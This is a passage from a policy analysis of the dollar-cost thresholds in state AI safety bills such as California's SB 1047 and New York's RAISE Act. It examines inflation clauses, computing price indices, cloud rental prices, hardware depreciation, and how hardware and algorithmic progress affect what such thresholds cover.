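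The bill also did not specify whether a developer's yearly audits and compliance statements would end once the threshold rose above an older model's deemed cost. The bill fixed that cost when training started but raised the threshold every January. For example, a model trained in 2025 at a deemed cost of $102 million would have exceeded the threshold that year but fallen below it from January 2026.

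Even very high inflation would have had a modest effect compared with rapid progress in chips. The biggest yearly rise in California's index since 1955 was 15.6%, in 1980. That is about a third of the 45% growth in computing per dollar for chip buyers between 2023 and 2025. The yearly average has fallen only once, by 0.3% in 2009. A similar fall would have lowered the threshold, because the clause adjusted it for both rises and falls in the index.

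### Nominal and constant dollars

At 3% inflation, a $100 million threshold adjusted for inflation rises to about $116 million after five years. If computing per dollar improves by 45% a year, it grows 6.4-fold over the same period. The adjusted threshold would then buy 7.4 times as many operations as the original did at the start.

Epoch AI gives two growth rates for computing per dollar. The 45% rate is in nominal dollars, the amounts people pay, so it applies to a threshold that isn't adjusted for inflation. The 49% rate is in constant dollars, which Epoch AI calculates with the consumer price index, so it applies to a threshold that rises with consumer prices.

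Epoch AI's 45% rate applies to a fixed dollar threshold, while its 49% rate already accounts for inflation and applies to a threshold that is adjusted for it. Over five years, these rates give factors of 6.4 and 7.3, so using 49% for a fixed threshold overstates the drift. (The 7.3 differs slightly from 7.4 because Epoch AI's two rates imply inflation of about 2.8%.) Adding 3% inflation to the 49% rate for an adjusted threshold counts inflation twice and gives a factor of 8.5.

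The table compares three ways of treating a $100 million threshold. It assumes that a nominal dollar buys 10^18 operations at the start, that this number grows by 45% a year and that consumer prices rise by 3% a year.

| Years | No adjustment | Adjusted for consumer prices | Adjusted for computing prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100m buys 10^26 operations | $100m buys 10^26 | $100m buys 10^26 |
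| 1 | $100m buys 1.45 × 10^26 | $103m buys 1.5 × 10^26 | $69m buys 10^26 |
| 3 | $100m buys 3.0 × 10^26 | $109m buys 3.3 × 10^26 | $33m buys 10^26 |
| 5 | $100m buys 6.4 × 10^26 | $116m buys 7.4 × 10^26 | $16m buys 10^26 |

The faster rise barely helps the threshold keep up with the largest training runs. If spending on the largest run starts at the threshold and grows 3.5-fold a year, after three years it is 39 times the adjusted threshold, compared with 43 times a fixed one.

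If chip rents are flat, only the inflation clause changes the number of operations the threshold pays for, raising it by 16% in five years. When rents rise faster than consumer prices, the clause offsets part of the fall in how much computing the threshold pays for. H100 rents rose so much between October 2025 and March 2026 that the clause would have offset little of that fall. A $100 million threshold would have had to rise to $138 million to keep paying for the same number of chip-hours, but California's clause would have raised it only to $103.1 million.

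### Adjusting for the price of computing

A legislature could cancel the drift by tying the threshold to the price of computing. The threshold would then fall as computing gets cheaper and always equal the price of 10^26 operations, as the last column of the table shows, so it would in effect be a threshold on operations. It would also lose its main attraction for small companies, because a developer spending $20 million on a training run would be over the threshold after five years.

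This works only if the index measures the same price that the law uses to calculate a model's cost. Official indices of computer prices cover much more than AI training. The U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private fixed investment, chained price index* (2026) tracks the prices that businesses pay for computers and related equipment. It rose by 5% between the first quarters of 2025 and 2026, faster than consumer prices in California. A $100 million threshold tied to it would have risen to about $105 million. Epoch AI found that a dollar spent on AI chips in 2025 bought 91% more performance than one spent in 2024. The periods differ, but a legislature that expected the index to follow the price of AI chip performance would have been badly wrong.

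### How statisticians measure the price of computing

Such an index is difficult to build because the product keeps changing. Suppose an old chip rents for $2 an hour, a new one that does twice as much work rents for $3, and neither rent changes. A customer who switches to the new chip pays $1.50 for the work that used to cost $2, a fall of 25%. A matched-model index compares each product's price only with its own earlier price, so it shows no change.

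The private rental indices have a similar limitation. SemiAnalysis publishes separate indices for the H100, A100 and B200, each in dollars per chip-hour. They show whether a particular chip is getting cheaper, but not how much a customer saves by moving to a better one.

Statisticians can account for better products with a hedonic index, which estimates how a product's features affect its price. Byrne, Corrado and Sichel (2021), in *The Rise of Cloud Computing*, built one for virtual machines, which are computers that customers rent over the internet. They collected 4,079 prices posted by Amazon between 2009 and 2016, covering 55 configurations. For each pair of neighbouring quarters, they fitted an equation of this form:

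log of price = constant + effects of processor power, memory, storage and other features + δ × second quarter

The last term is δ for prices from the second quarter and zero for prices from the first, so δ measures how much the price changed for machines with the same features. Because δ is a change in logarithms, the percentage change is e^δ − 1. A δ of −0.329 means prices fell by 28%. Linking the changes from every pair of quarters produces the index.

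The index fell from 100 in early 2009 to 48.7 at the end of 2016, a decline of about 7% a year. In most quarters it did not change. The largest drop, 28%, came in early 2014, when Amazon replaced most of its machines with much better ones at roughly similar posted prices. Microsoft began posting cloud prices around the same time, and Byrne and colleagues suspect that the competition contributed to Amazon's price cuts.

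This index would not suit a law on AI training. It uses on-demand list prices, and it gives a rarely rented machine as much weight as a popular one because Amazon does not publish sales by product. It also relies on Amazon's own measure of processor power, which the company had stopped publishing by 2021, and its equation has no feature for AI chips.

By contrast, the official index for hosting and other computing infrastructure services, published in the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026), fell only from 100 in December 2008 to 98.9 in December 2016. It covers more companies and services than the Amazon study, so the two should not match exactly, but the official method also tends to miss improvements in quality. At least until 2023, when a provider replaced one cloud service with another, the bureau assumed that the price had changed by the average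 for similar products. That would miss much of a jump in quality like Amazon's in 2014.

The official index also did not reflect the recent shortage of AI chips. Between October 2025 and March 2026 it fell by 2%, while the rent for one-year H100 contracts rose by 38%. A threshold tied to the index would have fallen slightly while each dollar bought much less computing on H100s. A companion series from the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics did rise by 4% between June and October 2026.

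The choice of method matters just as much for finished AI services. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied what companies charge for using their models to produce text and code. From January 2025 to July 2026, prices fell about 7% a year by matched-model methods and about 40% a year by Zhu's main hedonic index. The hedonic estimate has a wide 95% interval, from roughly 10% to 59%. It also depends on which benchmarks are used to measure a model's quality. When Zhu left out six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data, the decline was much slower under two of the methods.

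Computing for training is easier to measure than the quality of a model, because the main feature that matters under the laws is the number of operations. Zhu describes a study by Coyle and Nguyen that divided Amazon's prices by a unit of processing performance. A legislature could similarly adjust its threshold using dollars per operation, but it would have to choose the chips, the number format and the utilisation. The threshold would still correspond to a fixed number of operations, which the legislature could have written into the law directly.

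### Should the sum rise with consumer prices?

The case for adjusting the threshold for consumer prices is that this keeps it constant in real terms. At 3% annual inflation, $100 million ten years from now will be worth about $74 million in today's money. If computing prices rose in line with other prices, an unadjusted threshold would gradually cover smaller training runs by companies with smaller real budgets. An inflation clause prevents this without further legislation.

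Renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost the same in March 2026 as in mid-2024, while consumer prices in California rose by about 5% between June 2024 and February 2026. The same training run therefore became slightly cheaper in real terms, but its cost would have counted the same toward a legal threshold that wasn't adjusted for inflation.

Other US laws have kept the same dollar thresholds for decades while prices rose. Since 1990, the Fair Labor Standards Act, which sets the federal minimum wage and overtime rules, has generally covered a whole business once its annual sales reach $500,000. The California Department of Industrial Relations index rose 2.6-fold between 1990 and 2025, so an equivalent threshold would be about $1.3 million at Californian prices. Federal rules have required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000 since the early 1970s. Adjusted by the same index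 from 1972 to 2025, that threshold would be about $87,000.

Both laws came to cover smaller businesses and transactions as prices rose. They are a poor comparison for training-cost thresholds, because sales and cash payments usually grow with consumer prices, while the price of a computing operation has often fallen. An unadjusted training-cost threshold can shrink in real terms and still allow more computation each year. Raising it for inflation then exempts even larger training runs, which is hard to justify if the law is mainly meant to address what the models can do.

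The New York State Senate print that became law, the Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4668* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly bill do not adjust their dollar thresholds for inflation. In Illinois, an adjustment would have worked against developers, because a higher threshold would have removed the liability shield from models that cost slightly more than $100 million and used no more than 10^26 operations.

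Adjusting for consumer prices makes more sense for some of the other sums in these bills. SB 1047 also adjusted the $500 million damage threshold for critical harm in its provisions on cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. The cost of repairing buildings or replacing equipment tends to rise with general prices, so the adjustment would have kept the threshold at roughly the same level of real damage. In 2026 it would have been $515,436,400. New York, Michigan and Illinois set their damage thresholds at $1 billion with no adjustment. At 3% inflation, that would be worth about $744 million in today's money after ten years. Inflation would also reduce the real value of the maximum fines in New York and Michigan. Michigan's bill caps fines at $1 million per violation of its main safety duties.

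## Who decides what a training run cost, and at what price?

Under SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act, the developer works out the cost of its own training run, and the main limit is that its assessment must be reasonable. In October 2026, cloud companies listed the H100 at $1.99 to $12.29 an hour, so a developer could value a run of 30 million chip-hours at anywhere from about $60 million to $369 million.

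California's bill calculates a training run's cost using average market prices for cloud computing when training begins, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". The version of the New York State Senate bill that became law uses nearly the same words but requires the use of published prices in the United States. Neither text specifies how to calculate the average or which kind of price to use.

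### One chip, ten prices

A run of 30 million H100-hours is about as large as the one that produced Llama 3.1 405B. It would cost $100 million at a rental price of $3.33 per H100-hour. At 40% utilisation, it would use about 4.3 × 10^25 operations, so the operations tests in California and New York would have excluded it regardless of cost. Michigan's bill has no operations test, so whether the bill covered the run would depend on the rental price. The table uses list prices from IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), a vendor's guide with later updates. The guide took these prices from the sellers' own pages on 10 October 2026.

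| Seller and product | Price per H100-hour | Cost of 30 million hours |
|---|---|---|
| Runpod, Community Cloud (PCIe version) | $1.99 | $60 million |
| Runpod, Community Cloud (SXM version) | $2.69 | $81 million |
| Lambda, eight-chip machine | $3.99 | $120 million |
| Nebius | $4.50 | $135 million |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS), prepaid blocks | $5.97 | $179 million |
| CoreWeave, eight-chip machine | $6.16 | $185 million |
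| AWS, on demand | $6.88 | $206 million |
| Oracle, eight-chip machine | $10.00 | $300 million |
| Google, eight-chip machine | $11.06 | $332 million |
| Microsoft Azure, eight-chip machine | $12.29 | $369 million |

Prices vary partly because the products differ. The PCIe version of the H100 is slower than the SXM version, so the same training would take more than 30 million hours on it. Prices also depend on the level of service. Runpod lists an SXM chip at $4.39 on its Secure Cloud and $2.69 on its Community Cloud, where independent hosts supply the machines.

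A run of this size needs about 14,000 chips for 90 days, with fast connections between them. Chips in such a cluster can cost more than chips in a single machine. Lambda has listed H100 clusters at $6.16 per chip-hour for 16 chips and $5.54 for 256, while its eight-chip machine cost $3.99 per chip-hour in October. At $5.54, the example run costs $166 million. A developer would therefore struggle to defend a Community Cloud price as a reasonable measure of a frontier training run's cost, even though it is a published price for the same chip.

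### Which average?

An average price depends on which sellers it includes and how it weights them. The eight companies in the table have a mean on-demand SXM price of $7.36 and a median of $6.52, counting each company once and using Runpod's Secure Cloud price of $3.99. Akash Network, which runs a computing marketplace, cites a median of about $3.39 across 53 providers in September 2026. At these prices, the example run would cost $221 million, $196 million or $102 million, respectively. The 53-provider median is lower mainly because it includes many small, cheap sellers.

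Weighting each price by the amount of computing sold at that price would describe the market better, because a provider with a few hundred chips would count for much less than Microsoft. But sellers don't publish those amounts, so a developer would have to estimate them.

Location makes a smaller difference. In August 2026, AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* listed the H100 at $5.19 an hour in most US regions and $4.72 in foreign regions, about 10% less. By October the price was $5.97 everywhere. AWS's on-demand price still varied within the United States, from $6.88 in Virginia to $8.60 in northern California. New York's text would have excluded foreign prices, while California's did not specify a country.

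### Published prices and market prices

Cloud companies publish several prices for the same machine. In October 2026, Google's eight-chip H100 machine cost $11.06 per chip-hour on demand, $7.67 with a one-year commitment and $4.86 with a three-year commitment. In early December, the *Cloud Pricing* list from CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, had an H100 at $8.07 on demand and $2.78 at the "spot" price. Spot customers pay less because the seller can take the machine back at short notice. The example run costs $242 million at CoreWeave's on-demand price and $83 million at its spot price.

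On-demand prices are the easiest to find, but developers of large models rarely pay them. Cottier and colleagues asked several cloud providers for custom quotes and found that prices are negotiable and can be substantially lower than published. They concluded that the price for a three-year commitment is closest to what a developer would be quoted, even for a shorter contract, and used it by default in their cost estimates.

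Sometimes hardly anyone can buy at the advertised price. InfoQ (2026) cites an AWS customer who said such machines are rarely available on demand, which leaves prepaid reservations as the only practical way to get them. SemiAnalysis' price history lists on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April 2026.

New York's requirement for published prices probably raises the calculated cost of a training run. The long contracts that frontier developers sign often have no published price. Lambda lists no price for H100 clusters rented for more than a year and tells customers to contact its staff, and CoreWeave does the same for its GB300 machines. Published prices may still follow changes in the private ones. InfoQ notes that large customers' discounts are usually percentages of the list price, so a 15% increase in the list price also raises the discounted price by 15%.

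It is also unclear whether a published survey of private contracts, such as SemiAnalysis's, satisfies the New York text. The phrase "average published market prices" could mean an average of prices that sellers publish, which would exclude the survey, or a published average of market prices, which would include it.

When California's legislators were writing their clause, the estimated cost of a training run depended heavily on which price was used. For the second quarter of 2024, SemiAnalysis records an hourly H100 price of $4.77 on its composite index, $3.90 on demand and $2.35 at the midpoint of one-year contracts. At those prices, a run of 10^26 operations would have cost $335 million, $274 million and $165 million respectively. All three figures were above the bill's $100 million threshold, so the choice of price would not have changed which models the bill covered at the time.

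In October 2025, a run of 1.1 × 10^26 operations in 8-bit arithmetic, at 1.5 times the 16-bit speed, would have cost about $87 million at the one-year contract price and $146 million at the composite index price of $2.84. SB 1047 would have covered the run only at the index price.

### Computing on chips that only one company rents out

"Cloud compute" covers many products with different prices, and the bills do not specify a unit such as a chip-hour. The natural reading is that a developer should look up the rental price of the chips it used. This works for Nvidia chips, which dozens of companies rent out, but less well for Google and Amazon, which design their own AI chips and rent them out through their own clouds.

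Google Cloud charges $2.10 an hour for its TPU v5p and $1.35 for the newer v6e on "flex-start" terms, a cheaper option for customers who can wait for capacity. Google lists the chips' peak speeds as 459 and 918 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations would cost about $318 million on the v5p, $102 million on the v6e and $336 million on H100s rented from Google on flex-start terms. A developer using the v6e would therefore be just above a $100 million threshold, but would fall below it at 41% utilisation.

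If Google trains a model on its own chips, the market price used to value the run is largely a price that Google sets. Google is unlikely to cut rental prices for all its customers just to escape a safety law, since that would cost far more than compliance. But a developer that rents out its own chips has more influence over the market price than one using H100s. If nobody rents out a chip, it has no market price, and the developer would have to estimate one from similar chips.

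The rental price of chips also greatly exceeds what a company like Google pays to use its own. Cottier and colleagues had to estimate the cost of Google's TPUs, because Google did not sell the versions they studied. Scaling from the manufacturing cost of an H100 gave $2,200 for a TPU v4, while the price of a GPU with equivalent performance gave about $12,100. They used the geometric mean, roughly $5,200, and warned that training costs based on these figures are much less certain than those for GPUs.

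### The start of training

Rental prices can change considerably while a developer prepares a training run, so the pricing date matters. AWS's *Pricing and usage model updates for Amazon EC2 instances* (2025) announced cuts of up to 45% in the on-demand price of its H100 machines from 1 June 2025. At AWS's prices alone, a run that would have cost $150 million on 31 May could have cost about $83 million a day later. An average of many sellers' prices would have changed much less.

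AWS announced the price cut on 5 June and backdated it to 1 June. A developer that began training on 2 June and checked the price that morning would have seen the old price. Whether its cost assessment was reasonable would presumably depend on what it could have known that day.

The statutory date can also differ from the date the developer agreed its price. AWS charges the rate in force when a customer reserves a block of chips, even if the block starts after the rate has changed. Long contracts create a bigger gap. Suppose a developer signed a two-year contract in mid-2024 at $2.35 an hour and used 55 million hours of it for a run starting in October 2025. It would have paid $129 million, but its deemed cost would be $94 million at the October market price of $1.70.

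Developers also build new models on old ones. If a company finishes pre-training a model in autumn and starts a large new round of training on it the next spring, the bills do not specify whether the second round has its own start date and price.

### What owners pay

Many frontier developers own their chips or have private deals with a cloud company, so no rental bill shows what they paid. Cottier and colleagues compared three ways of estimating a model's cost: the cost of the hardware and electricity used in the final run, the price of the same chip-hours at cloud rental rates, and the cost of all the computing and research staff involved in developing the model.

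The hardware method begins with the purchase price of a chip. Servers typically raise this by a factor of 1.64, and the network connecting them adds another 23%. The method then assumes that the equipment loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, and charges the training run for the value lost while it was in use:

hardware cost of a run ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

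In this formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the yearly rate of continuous depreciation. An H100 bought for $30,000 in 2023 comes to about $60,500 with the server and network included. Training on it therefore costs $2.23 an hour when it is new and about 85 cents an hour three years later, before electricity. In March 2026, 10^26 operations on such chips would have cost their owner roughly $60 million plus electricity. At the one-year contract rent of $2.35 an hour, the deemed cost would have been $165 million.

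Using cloud rents roughly doubled the average cost estimate for the frontier models in the study. Cottier and colleagues still think rents are good enough for measuring how fast costs grow, but less reliable for an individual model whose developer owns its hardware or has a special partnership with a cloud company. They recommend the hardware method for frontier models where it is feasible. The California and New York bills use rents in thresholds that have to classify individual models, the purpose for which Cottier and colleagues consider rents less suited.

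There is still a good argument for using rents, because an owner that trains on its own H100s gives up the income from renting them out. In March 2026 that was far more than 85 cents an hour. The depreciation formula assumes steady progress in hardware, so it does not account for the shortage that made old chips valuable again. Using rents also treats owners and renters alike. If the law used actual cost, two developers could train identical models and only the one without its own chips might be covered.

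The two methods can be checked against real costs in only a few cases. Meta's researchers recorded 793.5 hours of training for their model OPT-175B at $2,500 an hour, or $1.98 million in total. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million from cloud rents, which was 25% too low, and $700,000 with the hardware method, which was 65% too low. For another model, BLOOM, the project's budget implied about $1.2 million for the final run. The cloud estimate was $2 million and the hardware estimate was $800,000, so the hardware method was closer.

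Buying the hardware for a training run costs far more than using it for one run. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, while the final run used up only $40 million in hardware value and electricity. People who give these two figures as the cost of GPT-4 may therefore differ only in what they count.

### Staff and experiments

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the full development cost of four models: GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Pay for research staff, including equity, made up 29% to 49% of the total, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy only 2% to 6%. The staff estimates rely on assumptions about how much time each contributor spent. Gemini Ultra had the highest staff share, partly because its paper names 941 contributors and partly because Google gets its own chips cheaply.

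"The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models" estimates that developing a model, including experiments, failed attempts and fine-tuning, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much computing as the final training run, with a median of 2.2. At the median, GPT-4's hardware cost rises to $90 million. If hardware made up 47% to 64% of the total, as it did across the four models studied, the whole project cost about $140 million to $190 million. None of the state bills counts staff costs, so their thresholds cover only part of the cost of building a model.

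The evidence for the factor of 2.2 comes from older projects. BLOOM's developers used about 63% of their computing on smaller models, and OPT's developers thought their total cost was roughly twice that of the largest run. Denain and Wu's more recent estimates of final runs' share of research computing range from about 10% for OpenAI in 2024 to 22.6% for MiniMax, so total research computing was between about four and ten times the final runs. These estimates suggest that the share has become much smaller, but the comparison is not exact, because a company's yearly total includes research for models it has not yet released, while Cottier and colleagues tried to estimate the computing behind one model.

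Whether experiments count as well as final runs would decide whether some companies are covered. In the year for which it disclosed its spending, MiniMax passed $100 million only if both count.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

The best-known dispute about the cost of a model arose because people compared different kinds of cost. DeepSeek's technical report on V3, published in December 2024, put the cost of training at $5.576 million. DeepSeek got this figure by multiplying 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, by an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. Pre-training took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

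DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also left out staff costs, and DeepSeek calculated it from an assumed market rent for computing, not from what it actually paid. New York's law would have required a similar figure, the developer's own assessment of the final run's cost at market rents.

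Many news reports nonetheless treated $5.6 million as the price of building the model and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on AI. SemiAnalysis responded in January 2025 that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware over its history. The two figures can both be right, because the $5.6 million is only the assumed rent on the chips while they trained V3. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the 2.788 million chip-hours took about 57 days. If each chip cost as much as an H100, buying the cluster with its servers and network would have cost around $124 million by Cottier and colleagues' method.

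The assumed hourly price could determine whether a distilled model exceeds New York's $5 million threshold. A distilled model that took as many H800-hours to train as V3 would exceed it at $2 an hour but not at $1.79.

### Where a training run begins and ends

New York's phrase "final training run" clearly excludes early experiments. A run that crashes and restarts from a saved copy is harder to classify, because the released model contains the work done before the crash. If the developer instead starts over from scratch, the first attempt presumably does not count.

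Reinforcement learning is a more serious problem because it is unclear whether it counts as part of the final run. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts many tasks, and a training program strengthens the patterns that led to good answers. Suppose a developer spends $80 million on pre-training and $40 million on reinforcement learning. The final run costs $120 million if it includes both stages, but $80 million if it ends with pre-training. A very literal reader might argue that the final run is only the reinforcement learning, because it comes last, but that reading would defeat the purpose of the law.

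Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at tasks rather than changing the model's weights. Erben and colleagues would count computing that directly changes the released model's weights, but a legislature that adopted this principle would still have to specify whether generating attempts qualifies.

Developers also use existing models to write artificial training examples, known as synthetic data. Generating this data can be expensive, but it happens before the new model's final training run, so a developer could move part of its spending out of that run by improving the data first. New York's rule on distillation would cover some of these models. It applies to training a smaller model on the output of a larger one, but only through "supervised" learning and only if the smaller model ends up with similar capabilities. A model the same size as the one that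 produced its training data would not qualify, and neither would one trained by reinforcement learning on a larger model's grades. Even where the rule applied, the cost of producing the data would not seem to count towards the $5 million, because New York defined compute cost by the final training run.

SB 1047 counted the computing used to train the model and did not use the phrase "final training run". Its wording could more easily include every stage of training, though it did not mention experiments or synthetic data.

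### How much freedom the developer has

Supporters saw the developer's role as a strength. Zvi Mowshowitz called New York's definition of compute cost "as clear and generous as one could hope". A developer knows its chips, running time and contracts better than any official. If it makes an honest estimate with a sensible method, it should not face penalties just because the attorney general would have chosen a different average. That certainty helps a company deciding whether to start a large run.

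One reader of Mowshowitz's article objected that a run costing $99 million would escape the law even if it exceeded 10^26 operations, and expected the loophole to become easier to use as hardware got cheaper. A developer whose cost is near the threshold has a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible prices. SB 1047 added another reason by capping some fines at a percentage of the same deemed cost.

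In his 2024 *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. At November 2026 list prices, the run would cost about $229 million on reserved H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. On reserved B300s, it would cost about $155 million in 16-bit arithmetic, or $77 million if 8-bit arithmetic fully doubled the speed. A developer using newer chips and shorter number formats could therefore be close enough to the $100 million threshold for the choice of price to determine whether the run exceeds it.

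The word "reasonably" rules out some choices. A court would probably reject a spot price from a small marketplace as the average market price for thousands of connected chips. It would have more trouble choosing between a survey of one-year contract prices and an average of the large cloud providers' three-year prices, because both are plausible measures of the market price.

Enforcement would also be difficult because a developer that considers itself below the threshold has nothing to file. New York's signed act prohibited knowingly false or misleading statements in the documents it required, but only large developers had to produce them, and the act did not require anyone to submit a cost calculation. The attorney general would first have to suspect that a run was close to $100 million. Cottier and colleagues consider their own hardware estimates for GPU-trained models accurate only to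 within a factor of three or four, so a run that outsiders estimate at $60 million could have cost well over $100 million.

### Could a price index settle it?

A law could remove much of this freedom by naming an index of chip rental prices. Several now exist, but they measure different things and give different prices. The CCIR rows in the table come from *Vast.ai Observatory* (2026), a page by CCIR, a little-known index publisher with three H100 series, apparently one for each tier of provider.

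| Series | Date in 2026 | H100 price per hour | Cost of 30 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts (midpoint) | April | $2.40 | $72 million |
| CCIR, third tier | 3 May | $2.40 | $72 million |
| SemiAnalysis, composite | March | $2.80 | $84 million |
| CCIR, second tier | 3 May | $3.74 | $112 million |
| CCIR, first tier | 3 May | $6.52 | $196 million |

SemiAnalysis' composite index illustrates the choices involved. Every hour, SemiAnalysis reduces each provider's prices to a single figure, then averages these figures, giving the largest clouds more weight. It blends in contract survey results gradually so that a new survey does not make the index jump. It also limits how far any input can move in one step, to screen out implausible prices. If a provider's price is missing, it uses the last one for a limited time.

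These features make the index steadier and harder to manipulate with a single false quote, which would suit a legal test. They can also make it slower to reflect real market changes. SemiAnalysis's one-year contract index more closely tracks the kind of deal large customers make, but it relies on what buyers and sellers choose to report.

SemiAnalysis prefers inputs that move with the market over static list prices. New York's clause seems to include both. Azure's list prices for its two main H100 machines date from December 2023 and March 2024, according to IntuitionLabs. An average of published prices would give those old figures full weight, even if the market had changed a lot since.

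SemiAnalysis does not disclose the exact weights or full list of inputs for its price index, and it reserves the right to refine them. If a statute named this index, a private company's technical revision could bring a model under the law or remove it from coverage. The company also sells price data to firms with an interest in the result. A legislature could reduce these problems by fixing the method in advance, requiring the publisher to disclose it, and using a monthly average instead of the price on one day. The law would also need a substitute in case the publisher closed the index.

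SemiAnalysis' composite indices also do not cover Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. A developer using those chips would need another price or an agreed way to convert its chip-hours into H100-hours. A conversion based on peak speed would overrate chips that perform well below their specifications. One based on measured performance would require tests on a model similar to the developer's own.

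## Does a line that rises as hardware improves still track danger?

If AI models become dangerous at some fixed level of ability, a dollar threshold tracks the danger badly, because the same sum buys more computing as hardware improves. At the 45% yearly gain that chip buyers saw between 2023 and 2025, $100 million buys three times as many operations after three years, and a model trained for just under that sum is still outside the law. But better training methods probably do more than cheaper chips to increase the ability of models that fall under the threshold, and they do so just as much when the threshold is set in operations as when it is set in dollars.

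### What cheaper hardware changes

Heim and Koessler argue that cheaper computing lets more developers cross a given operations threshold but doesn't make the models above it safer. The EU's AI Act nonetheless requires the European Commission to update the Act's thresholds in light of "increased hardware efficiency", among other developments. Heim and Koessler suspect this wording reflects a misunderstanding. A dollar threshold makes the same adjustment automatically, because a fixed sum buys more operations as computing gets cheaper, so no one has to justify the change.

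The growing number of developers who can reach a given level could even be a reason not to raise the threshold. If twenty companies can train a model that only two could train before, each model is as risky as it was, but the chance that at least one company is careless goes up.

### How much more ability the same money buys

Algorithmic progress is the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. If methods improve 2.5-fold in a year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need 4 × 10^25 next year. In 2024 Anson Ho and co-authors estimated from 231 language models that the requirement had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.7-fold gain each year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly twofold to sixfold a year, also from a 2024 study.

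Newer estimates disagree widely. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and fitted this equation:

capability = k × log(operations) + b

Here k measures how much ability extra computing adds, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across three families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing needed for a fixed score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. The uncertainty is large. Two of the Llama families imply a fourfold or fivefold yearly gain, the third implies about twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

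Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, pooled four estimates, including the 2024 one, and estimated a rate of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Tadepalli gave half the weight to a measure of the computing needed to run a model, because the paper is about AI systems doing research. Averaging only the three training estimates gives a little under twofold a year. Much of the underlying data predates 2024, and AI companies now report that AI is speeding up their research, so the current rate may be higher.

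The next table multiplies these rates by hardware progress to compare the best model under each threshold after three years with the best one at the start. The comparison uses effective compute, which is the number of operations adjusted for better methods.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Under an operations line | Under a dollar line, if computing per dollar grows 45% a year |
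|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli, low end | 1.5-fold | 3.5 times | 11 times |
| Tadepalli, pooled | 2.5-fold | 16 times | 48 times |
| Halving every 8.4 months (2024) | 2.7-fold | 20 times | 59 times |
| Ho and colleagues, central | 6-fold | 216 times | about 660 times |

In every row, the dollar line is about three times as loose as the operations line. Cheaper hardware accounts for the whole difference, which disappears if hardware rental prices stay flat. On the pooled estimate, hardware accounts for 29% of the yearly doublings and better methods for the rest. Most of the argument against a dollar line on grounds of danger therefore also applies to an operations line left at 10^26.

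The calculation assumes that every developer benefits equally from better methods, which may be wrong. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implied for 2012 to 2023. They removed modern components from small models one by one and measured how much more computing the models needed. In small training runs, these components and others from the literature accounted for less than a hundredfold gain, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining gain came from switching to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and from better balancing model size and training data. Both changes help more as training runs grow.

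Some of the apparent yearly progress may therefore come from developers training ever larger models. A developer whose runs stay the same size would gain less than the table suggests. But the experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters, so applying the results to a $100 million run means extrapolating very far.

### A $150 million model for $1 million

*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, made a widely quoted forecast that combined hardware and algorithmic progress. It estimated that a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $155 million in 2024. Assuming that computing per dollar would double every 2.1 years and algorithmic efficiency every 8.4 months, it projected that matching that model's performance would cost less than $1 million by 2028.

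*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for a US agency that would approve frontier models before release, repeats the forecast and adds that the cost would drop below $100,000 before 2030. The agency would then want to raise its operations threshold to keep its workload manageable, but also to lower it to keep covering dangerous models. One AI chip cost about $30,000, so *Certified Safe* argues that without an increase, the agency would end up regulating anyone with a few chips.

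That last step confuses the cost of reaching a given ability with the cost of performing a given number of operations. The $1 million model of 2028 would be cheap mainly because it needed only about 2 × 10^24 operations, so a threshold of 10^26 would not cover it. The cost of performing 10^26 operations falls only as hardware improves, and CNAS expected it to be $30 million in 2029. An agency would have to regulate owners of a few chips only if it kept lowering its threshold to cover equally able models as they came to need fewer operations.

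The evidence so far suggests that algorithms have, if anything, improved faster than CNAS forecast. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among major developers, the computing needed to score 15% (adjusted for guessing) on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold after January 2023. At the CNAS rate, it would have fallen about ninefold by March 2025. Progress shared by the whole field was about 7.5-fold, close to the CNAS rate, and individual companies' own techniques account for much of the rest. But 15% is a low score, and those techniques may include training small models on the output of larger ones, which shifts part of the cost to the larger models.

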